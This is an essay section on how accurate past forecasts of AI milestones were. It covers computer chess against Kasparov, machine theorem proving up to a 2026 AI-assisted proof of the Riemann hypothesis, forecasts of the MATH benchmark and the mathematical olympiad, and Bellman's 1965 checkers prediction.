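In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulties with computers. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Kasparov had ruled out the next twelve years, so R for this easier milestone is at most 0.07, by far the lowest of any chess forecast here.

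The defeat did not change Kasparov's opinion of his own chances. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and told a French magazine, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" This forecast was wrong, but it has no delay ratio because "never" is not a date. When Hsu and colleagues asked him about their planned machine, he accepted that a computer searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Deep Blue later beat him at about a fifth of that speed.

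Larsen's defeat had the opposite effect on Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, who had once laughed at Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast. *The Pentagon Plays Chess* (Lawson, 1989), a magazine article published in January 1989, reports Berliner's warning that his team would have a machine stronger than Kasparov in about three years. The actual wait was 8.3 years, so R is 2.8. Two months later, *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989), by the grandmaster and columnist, gave Berliner's forecast as within four years, which lowers R to 2.0.

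Lawson calls Berliner the head of the Deep Thought project, but Hsu and colleagues say that none of the university's computer chess faculty were connected with their team. Berliner's own machine, Hitech, was a rival. He was therefore in a worse position to know Deep Thought's prospects than Lawson's description suggests.

Lawson, who had not played in a tournament for ten years, also played a half-hour game against Deep Thought by telephone. Levy had advised him to do nothing and do it very well. The machine made strategic errors on its third and fourth moves, and Lawson had a winning position by move 32, but he ran short of time and lost. Levy then said he would happily bet £100,000 that Berliner would not beat the world champion within three years. He would have won the bet, but he only had to be right that such a machine was not imminent.

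### The Edmonton survey

The sixth World Computer Chess Championship took place in Edmonton, Canada, from 28 to 31 May 1989, and Deep Thought won it convincingly. During the event, 43 computer scientists and strong players forecast when a program would be able to beat the human world champion. The results appear in Levy and Newborn's 1991 book. Whitley's newsgroup summary gives a mean of 2005 for the dated answers and a median of about 2000, apparently estimated by eye. Hsu said 1994, and Larry Kaufman, a chess master and programmer, said 1995. Robert Hyatt, co-author of the program Cray Blitz, said 2000. Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never.

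The actual wait from Edmonton was just under eight years. The median forecast was about eleven years, so R is about 0.7. Using the mean gives 0.5, but the mean is a worse summary of the group because a few very late dates can raise it and it has to leave out answers of "never". The median can count "never" as the latest answer. The 43 respondents were at an event where they could watch the strongest chess machine yet built. If the median was 2000, at least 22 of them gave a date at least three years too late or answered "never".

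However, the measured error depends heavily on which match counts as mastery. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, writes in the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that Kasparov was still a much stronger player than Deep Blue in 1997. Levy (1997) placed Deep Blue among the world's top four after the match, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not put it clearly first. Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz in 2006. If that match counts as mastery, the median answer has an R of about 1.6, and the Edmonton group was too optimistic.

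The survey question was only about when a program would be able to defeat the champion. Deep Blue did that in 1997, so 0.7 is the fairer ratio. Whitley and Hyatt both thought the question was about a match for supremacy, and Whitley required the computer to be demonstrably superior.

### The last six years before the match

Forecasts did not become reliably better as the date approached. Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, computer scientists at the University of Alberta, edited the 1990 book with a preface by Thompson, and wrote there that it might "still take a few years to defeat Kasparov". Both sounded more cautious the next year in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of statements for a conference panel. Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would not win a match against the champion "for a long time to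 come". He argued that it was still easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even if it ran 1,000 times faster. Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within a decade and a 12-game match within 25 years. His forecast was correct, but 25 years was more than four times as long as Deep Blue needed.

Larsen was equally cautious in 1993, after beating IBM's machine 2½–1½ in a four-game match in Copenhagen. He said it was nonsense to think that IBM could beat Kasparov in 1994, but "Maybe in twenty more years." He was right about 1994, but his twenty years, if taken as a date, were wrong by a factor of almost five, a larger factor than Simon and Newell's in 1957.

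When Whitley asked Hyatt in March 1993 whether he still thought 2000 was right, Hyatt changed his forecast to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years studying how to evaluate an isolated passed pawn, one with no friendly pawn on either side to protect it and no enemy pawn able to stop it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and a person can usually tell which, but a program could not search far enough ahead to find out. Hyatt thought programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge. Four more years of expert work had made his forecast worse, lowering his R from 0.7 in 1989 to about 0.24 if he meant 2010, or 0.15 if he meant 2020.

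Yet Hyatt's own figures implied a much earlier date. He thought Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. If programs gained 50 points a year, they would close that gap in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999. He correctly identified their remaining weaknesses but assumed that programmers had to fix them before a machine could win.

Six contributors to the same newsgroup discussion, including Hyatt, predicted when a computer would beat the champion or reach champion strength. Two gave dates that were too early, 1994 and 1996, and the other four gave dates of 2003 or later. Steven Edwards had won a bet that a program would reach a rating of 2,400 by the end of 1990. He then bet his winnings that one would reach champion strength by the end of 1995, which was too early.

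Several forecasters also overestimated how long computers would take to go from winning a game against the world champion to winning a match. Don Wedding expected the champion to lose a single game in 1996 and a match in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match 4–2. It won the rematch 15 months later, whereas Wedding had expected a gap of 24 years.

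Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, made one of the last forecasts. After Kasparov's 1996 victory, he told his introductory class that it would be "many years" before computers could challenge the best humans. He admitted his mistake the following year in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott 1997). "Many years" is too vague to calculate a delay ratio (R), but even if it meant only five years, R would be about 0.25.

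The table also includes a forecast by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported it shortly after Kasparov beat the computer of that name in an exhibition.

| Forecast of a computer beating or overtaking the champion | Made | Date or wait named | Actual wait (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from the trend in ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
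| Berliner | January 1989 | about 3 years | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Hsu, Edmonton survey | May 1989 | 1994 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Kaufman, Edmonton survey | May 1989 | 1995 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Median, Edmonton survey | May 1989 | about 2000 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Levy, Edmonton survey | May 1989 | 2014 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Adams | by February 1990 | within 4 years | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Deep Thought's designers | October 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | 6.6 | 3.8 |
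| Marsland | 1991 | within 25 years | about 6 | 0.2 |
| Larsen | 1993 | 20 years | about 4 | 0.2 |
| Hyatt | March 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The later chess forecasts fell on both sides of the true date, and many were too cautious. The designers' ratio of 3.8 is the only one in the table between 3 and 4, and they were naming an early possibility. A ratio of 0.25 is as large a miss as a ratio of 4, since both are off by a factor of four. These forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember and reprint striking ones. The Edmonton survey is better evidence because a whole group was asked the same question on the same occasion.

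Levy's 1986 extrapolation was more accurate than most of the judgements, although Kaufman came slightly closer. In an interview quoted by Müller and Schaeffer, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said that people looking at such graphs accepted the trend so far but expected a "tailing off" at a rating of 2,200. When programs passed that level, they expected it at 2,400, and then at 2,500.

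The doubters were partly right, because faster hardware brought diminishing returns. Between the late 1970s and 1988, programs gained about 600 points from seven or eight doublings in speed, or nearly 80 points each, and apparently about half as much from each later doubling. Those smaller gains were still enough to close the gap. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) attributed the rise of chess machines to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. The extrapolations followed that kind of steady growth, whereas Hyatt and Schaeffer looked mainly at what programs could not yet understand.

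### What Levy remembered

Levy's case also shows why a forecaster's own recollections are a poor record. In his 2016 article he wrote that most of his public predictions had been "spot on". For chess he listed his two winning bets and the 1986 article, in which he remembered naming 1997. He left out his 1973 science-fiction remark and his answer at Edmonton. There he gave the year 2014, only three years after his extrapolation and about seven months before Deep Thought beat him.

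He may have answered 2014 rather than 1994 because he had come to believe that brute force was not enough. In a chapter for Marsland and Schaeffer's 1990 book, he proposed a way to beat Kasparov through better chess knowledge, which the editors thought would be quite difficult to carry out.

The omission may not have been deliberate. Levy admitted in the same article that he had been badly wrong about Go, and his 1997 review examined two decades of chess predictions to see who was nearly right. But anyone who relied on the 2016 account would calculate his delay ratio for the chess championship as 1.0, while the ratio for his Edmonton answer is 0.3.

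## Mathematics, from new theorems to competition problems

In the 1957 speech, Simon and Newell also forecast that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Simon later counted this as fulfilled on time, which would make the delay ratio R no more than 1. In 1997, the closest match Sullivan could think of was a proof from 1996, which makes R about 4. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. For anyone who requires a result of that importance, R is about 7. The three values differ because people can interpret the forecast's wording differently.

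### The wording of the 1957 forecast

Simon's speech suggests that by "prove" he meant discovering a proof, not just checking one. He told his audience that the Logic Theorist could discover proofs, and in a passage that Conversable Economist reprints, he added that he did not mean verifying them, since a simple algorithm could do that.

The word "discover" is harder to interpret. Simon spoke of discovering *proofs*, so "discover and prove" may only be an emphatic way of saying that the machine finds the proof by itself. But mathematicians often use "discovering a theorem" to mean noticing that something is true before anyone has asked. On that reading, a problem posed by a person can never qualify, however hard it is. Sullivan made this distinction about his own candidate, writing that the program had proved the theorem but had not discovered it.

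A theorem is "new" if it had not been proved before. This excludes new proofs of old theorems, such as the Logic Theorist's, but includes old conjectures once they are proved. For example, a conjecture from 1859 would become a new theorem if someone first proved it in 2026.

The remaining term, "important", has no agreed test. A workable test is whether mathematicians had singled out the question as worth answering before a machine answered it. This at least prevents anyone from calling a result important merely because a machine found it. But importance is still a matter of degree, and most of the disagreement about R comes from this word.

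### Candidates from 1966 to 1996

If Simon was right that the forecast came true on time, some theorem from before November 1967 must qualify. The best candidate is SAM's lemma, a result about lattices, which are ordered structures in which any two elements have a lowest element above both and a highest element below both. SAM, short for Semi-Automated Mathematics, was a series of programs that James Guard and his colleagues wrote in the 1960s. The fifth program helped settle an open question about one class of lattices in 1966, and the team published the work in January 1969. R is 0.9 using the 1966 date and 1.1 using the publication date.

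The program carried out logical steps while a mathematician followed its progress and could steer it, so the credit for the proof belongs to both. The lemma is also minor. People who build theorem-proving programs remember it, largely because they went on using it as a test problem, but few other mathematicians had been waiting for it.

The four-colour theorem has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1852, so its importance is not in doubt. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in the summer of 1976, 18.6 years after the speech, which gives an R of 1.9.

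Appel and Haken showed, largely by hand, that any map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest such map. That ruled out a smallest map needing five colours, and therefore any map needing five. The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could have done its part by hand. But it applied a fixed procedure to a list of cases, as part of an argument that people had devised, which is close to the verifying that Simon had set aside.

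Sullivan grouped the theorem with another that had required both computers and human thought, the non-existence of a finite projective plane of order 10. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. Clement Lam's group at Concordia University in Montreal finished a computer search in 1988 that found none. R is 3.1 for this result, but here too people reduced the problem to a long list of cases and programmed the computer to search them.

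EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, came much closer to the forecast in October 1996. It solved a problem about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations were enough to define it. Two of them allow the terms joined by "or" to change places and to be grouped in any way. The third is

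not( not(x or y) or not(x or not y) ) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies these equations, and Robbins wanted to know whether every algebra that satisfies them is Boolean. According to an Argonne press release that Sullivan quoted, some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the question.

Before EQP started, Steve Winker had narrowed the problem by showing that the answer was yes if one could always find two elements c and d for which not(c or d) equals not c. McCune wrote the program and chose the settings for the search. EQP then combined equations for about eight days until it proved that such a pair always exists. It searched without human guidance and found a chain of equations that nobody had known. This is finding a proof in Simon's sense. The actual wait was 38.9 years, so R is 3.9.

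It is again doubtful whether the result was "important". Mathematicians had known the Robbins problem for sixty years, but little else in mathematics depended on the answer. The date has also made the result look more significant for the history of forecasting than it is. It came seven months before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so anyone who scored the 1957 forecasts in the summer of 1997 could find two of them late by almost the same factor.

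### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody can make the same objection to the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes up to x never strays from a standard smooth estimate by much more than √x times the logarithm of x, which is about as regular as the primes could be.

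On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. This was 69.0 years after the speech, so R is 6.9.

Alpöge published the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check each step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the code compiled and, with two separate tools, that its final theorem was the same statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for the library. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers and in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. The number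 theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check on computers at the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files. A second kernel, written independently by other people, found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

The proof therefore satisfies "prove", "important" and "new" better than any earlier candidate, though the machine did only part of the work by Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

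His main example of such a contribution is technical. In the twentieth century, mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, used polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes of length X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts.

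Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. This is nearly the reverse of 1976, when Appel and Haken understood their argument and left the cases to the machine. Even so, experts guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to Konstantin Kakaes's report in *Quanta Magazine*, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Kakaes contrasted this with the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

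A result reported in August 2026 is much smaller than the November proof, but it fits "discover" better if the word means that the machine must think of the theorem as well as prove it. Anthropic reported that staff had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it produced a new theorem on a related question, which nobody had requested. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined how the work related to earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it the first major advance by AI on the distribution of prime numbers.

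The ratio R is 6.9 whichever candidate from 2026 is chosen. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists several other candidates from that year. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

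| Candidate theorem | Date | Actual wait (years) | R | Weakest point under the 1957 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lemma | 1966, published 1969 | 9 to 11 | 0.9 to 1.1 | minor, and a person could steer the program |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 18.6 | 1.9 | people devised the proof |
| No projective plane of order 10 | 1988 | 31 | 3.1 | people designed the search |
| Robbins conjecture | October 1996 | 38.9 | 3.9 | little depended on the answer |
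| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 68.5 | 6.9 | a person posed the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 69.0 | 6.9 | a person posed the problem and guided the work |

The ratio ranges from about 1 to about 7, even though the dates are undisputed. The theorem forecast is still easier to assess than the music forecast, because nobody can now reasonably deny that it has come true. The actual wait was at most 69 years, so R is at most 6.9.

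The Robbins proof is probably the fairest single finish line. It was the first time a program found, without help during the search, a proof that mathematicians had wanted for decades. But its ratio of 3.9 is not a reliable second case, alongside chess, of a forecast that was four times too early, because the same record gives 1.9 or 6.9 if importance counts for more than independence.

### Forecasting a test score

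Since 2021, forecasters have mostly made the opposite error in mathematics. They expected AI to take longer than it did.

MATH is a set of mathematics competition problems that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released in 2021 to test AI models. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. At least one person told the group that the test was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do. In August 2021 the group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, to predict the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and about 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high.

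*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score on 30 June 2022, the day Google announced its Minerva model, was 50.3%. AI had reached roughly the level forecast for 2025, three years early.

These forecasts give a score for each date, whereas the delay ratio requires a date for each achievement. The conversion takes a chosen score and compares the date for which the forecasters expected it with the date when a model reached it. For a score of about 50%, the forecast wait was 3.9 years and the actual wait was 0.9, so R is about 0.2. Because 50.3% is slightly below 52%, a stricter comparison could use a later record. The best score was 69.6% by June 2023, so R would still be at most 0.5.

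The same jump makes the lowest forecast, 12.7%, look perfect. The best score had apparently stayed at about 7% until Minerva, so AI passed 12.7% on exactly the day the forecasters had named. R for that finish line is therefore 1.0, although the score that day was four times as high as they expected. If Google had waited one more day, the score on 30 June would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. R for 50% would have barely changed, so R is steadier than the score on a fixed date when progress comes in jumps, but it ignores how far a result overshoots the finish line.

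Each forecaster on Hypermind spread their probability over all the possible scores. Such a distribution is judged by the percentile where the true result falls. A result at the 50th percentile matches the forecaster's median, while one at the 99th means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a score that high or higher. One extreme result may be bad luck, but over many forecasts only about a tenth of the results should fall outside the middle 90%.

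The method works equally well for a distribution over dates. As with the Edmonton chess survey, the median date gives the forecast wait, and so the delay ratio R, which shows how far off the central guess was. The probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by the day it did shows how surprised the forecaster should have been.

By this test the 2021 forecasts did badly. Steinhardt found that the true score fell in the far tail of the Hypermind distribution. The platform limited how widely people could spread their probability, but this probably explains only a small part of the error. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. AI's 2022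 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Specialists did no better. Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, predicted in 2021 that the best score in July 2025 would be 30%, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. His R is about 0.2. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces the statement in which he recalled this forecast and announced one of the results described below.

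A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters should spread their probability widely when a test is new and few people have tried it, because a low score then gives little information about how fast models will improve. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The forecasters of 2021 had almost no measured trend on MATH to extrapolate, but they could have looked at the history of other tests.

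Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the true score for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published in July 2022. Scores then kept rising until the test was nearly useless for comparing models. The forecasting site Metaculus settled its question on the subject, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

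The 2021 contest also covered three other tests, and their results show that the error was not general pessimism about AI. Progress was much faster than forecast on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and somewhat faster on a video test. It was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can resist pictures altered to fool them.

### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

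The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In November 2021, two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold level by 2025. Christiano put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky said it was at least 16%.

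Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out in advance how each of them should gain or lose credibility. No money was at stake. He measured the difference in bits, which are the standard unit for scoring probabilities. Someone who gives an event probability p receives a score of

log₂ p if it happens, and log₂ (1 − p) if it does not

Both scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero is better. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would beat Christiano by log₂(0.16/0.08), which is 1 bit. If it did not, Christiano would win by log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. This difference is fair because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would be weak evidence about which of them was right. Gold would be stronger evidence because Christiano gave it half the probability that Yudkowsky did.

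Christiano put an unusual amount of work for an online argument into his 8% forecast. At first he thought 2025 was out of reach. Then he looked at past problems and the scores needed for gold, and raised his figure the same week. He saw that AI could win gold if the contest happened to include several problems of kinds that suit computers, such as geometry and some inequalities. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the harder, less standard problems. He gave only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest up to 2025.

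In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced language models that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each failed only on problem 6 and scored 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), which was just enough for gold. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers and agreed on every score.

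Luck played a part, as Christiano had expected. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A slightly harder fifth problem could have kept both companies below the gold threshold. But both models were language models working in ordinary prose, which Christiano had considered the less likely route.

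Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, had followed the question since 2022. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, a year after an AI had reached silver level and about a week before the announcements.

A larger group had answered the same question in 2022, during a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on all kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, reports that the experts had given what happened at the Olympiad a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The last column of the table converts each probability to bits of surprise, −log₂ p.

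| Forecaster | Made | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | at least 16% | at most 2.6 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 45% | 1.2 |

At the time, a reader told Christiano that most people in deep learning would give an even higher figure than Yudkowsky, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him. The experts' figure was within a percentage point of Christiano's, which settles the dispute in his favor.

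None of these figures was necessarily a mistake. Events with a probability of 8% should happen about one time in twelve, and Christiano wrote shortly before the contest that progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Several questions taken together give stronger evidence of error. On MATH, the experts had given the outcome a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3%. Across four tests of AI, including MATH and the Olympiad, the experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. Because better language models raised all four scores at once, these results are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

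The tournament's forecasters were much too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They underestimated progress on MATH partly because they had not kept up with the news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55% because, as Steinhardt explains, they had missed Minerva.

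The delay ratio R can't be calculated from a probability for a single deadline, because it requires a median date. All the probabilities in the table are below 50%, so each forecaster's median was later than the contest and R is below 1. The exact value depends on how the forecaster expected the chances to grow. If Christiano had thought every contest from 2022 onwards equally likely to bring gold, his 8% would mean about 2% a year and a median more than thirty years away. He surely expected the chances to rise, which would make the median much earlier, but he gave no date.

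Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and both models failed on problem 6 that year. One year later, in July 2026, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

By 2026 forecasters had seen AI repeatedly exceed expectations in mathematics, but they still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for years. According to Mowshowitz, the community forecast on Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He warns that many users had not updated their answers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Williams reports.

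The delay ratio is a poor guide to such late misses. If the July forecast means 2040, the forecast wait was about thirteen and a half years and the actual wait about four months, so R is 0.03. A forecast of 2035 made one week before the proof has an R of about 0.002. The second forecast was five years more accurate, yet its ratio is further from 1 by a factor of more than ten. Donald Michie's late stake in the Levy bet had a high ratio for a similar reason. Close to the event, the error in years is more informative. For the 2035 forecast, it is between eight and nine years.

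Forecasts stated as probabilities avoid this problem. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann, would be solved by the end of 2026. That is 3.3 bits of surprise, slightly less than Christiano's for the Olympiad. Claude did far worse. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, or 11 bits of surprise, and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. He thinks its biggest error was overlooking that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

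The proof changed what people expected of other problems. Within a week, traders on one market raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new price was an overreaction.

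## Bellman's 1965 forecast that checkers would be solved in ten years

In February 1965 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short paper by Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had objected to Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957. Haworth (2020) reprints it in full in a supplement to *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*. Bellman described a way to compute perfect play and wrote that it seemed "safe to predict" that within ten years checkers would be "a completely decidable game". Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta completed the solution on 29 April 2007, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The actual wait was 42.2 years, so the delay ratio R is 4.2.

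Bellman's 1958 letter from the RAND Corporation, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, mocked Simon and Newell's optimism. Seven years later he made an optimistic prediction of his own, also with a ten-year deadline. It came true slightly later relative to its deadline than their chess forecast, whose R is 3.95. Bellman had better grounds for his prediction than Simon and Newell had for theirs, because he could describe a complete method, and part of that method eventually worked.

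### Working backwards

Bellman had invented dynamic programming, a technique for solving a problem with many stages by starting from the last one. In a board game, the last stage is a position whose result is obvious. Bellman gave such a position the value 1 if White has won, −1 if White has lost and 0 if it is a draw. The next step is to go back one move. If it is White's turn and any move leads to a position worth 1, the current position is also worth 1, because White can choose that move. If every move leads to −1, the current position is worth −1. When it is Black's turn, Black chooses the lowest value instead. For a White move and Black's reply together, the rule is

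f(p) = max over White's moves of [ min over Black's replies of f(resulting position) ]

where f(p) is the value of position p. Repeating this step gives a value to every earlier position, and so shows the best move in each.

Kings complicate the procedure because they can move backward, while ordinary pieces move only forward until they reach the far side and become kings. Two positions with kings can therefore lead to each other, so neither has to come first. Bellman separated reversible moves, such as a king's move without a capture, from irreversible ones, such as captures and advances by ordinary pieces. He then put positions connected by reversible moves into the same set. Once play leaves a set, it can never return, so a computer can work through the sets in order, starting with those nearest the end of the game.

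This makes each step small. In a chess ending with only kings and pawns, the two kings are the only pieces whose moves players can undo, so a set contains at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, positions. Bellman saw no difficulty in storing that many values in a computer's fast memory, and he thought existing machines could handle the great majority of these endings.

Checkers looked even more promising, because no move is reversible until somebody gets a king. To limit the problem kings posed, Bellman assumed that people could tell who was winning once there were five or more kings on the board. He admitted that this was false for some composed problems, but thought it was true in actual play. RAND published its own edition of the paper, *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (Bellman, 1964), and its summary suggests that under this assumption, computers of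 the day would "in all probability" be enough for the whole game. Bellman allowed ten years for bigger computers to make the assumption unnecessary. He probably considered this a cautious forecast, since he already had the method and needed only better hardware.

Bellman was more careful about chess, where he thought a rigorous treatment of the middle game was as far away as ever. He predicted that his techniques would handle endings with pawns and other pieces "within ten years or so", but he didn't specify how many pieces, so that forecast has no delay ratio.

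### Five hundred billion billion positions

Bellman limited the size of each set but did not count the sets. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) puts the number of possible positions in checkers at about 5 × 10²⁰ and gives a separate count for each number of pieces. The table shows how long an IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, would have taken to process these positions and how much storage they would have needed. The machine could do about 15 million additions a minute, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The times allow only one addition for each position, and the storage figures allow two bits, enough to mark a position as a win, loss, draw or still unknown.

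| Pieces on the board | Positions | Time on an IBM 7094 | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 7.4 million | 30 seconds | 1.8 megabytes |
| up to 6 | 2.7 billion | 3 hours | 670 megabytes |
| up to 8 | 444 billion | 3 weeks | 110 gigabytes |
| up to 10 | 39 trillion | 5 years | 10 terabytes |
| up to 24 (the whole game) | 5 × 10²⁰ | 63 million years | 125 million terabytes |

The real times would have been much longer, because finding a position's value takes far more than one addition. Sources differ on whether the Alberta team finished the eight-piece positions in 1993 or as late as 1996. Either way, the work took at least four years on faster machines, compared with the three weeks given in the table.

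Ten years of hardware improvements could not have closed this gap. If computers doubled in speed every 19 months, roughly the rate in the history of computer chess, a 1975 machine would have been about 80 times as fast as the 7094 but would still have needed 800,000 years for the whole game. Bellman's method only has to examine positions that can arise from the start, and Schaeffer and Lake estimated that slightly fewer than 10¹⁸ could arise in sensible play. Even those would have taken the 1975 machine about 1,600 years.

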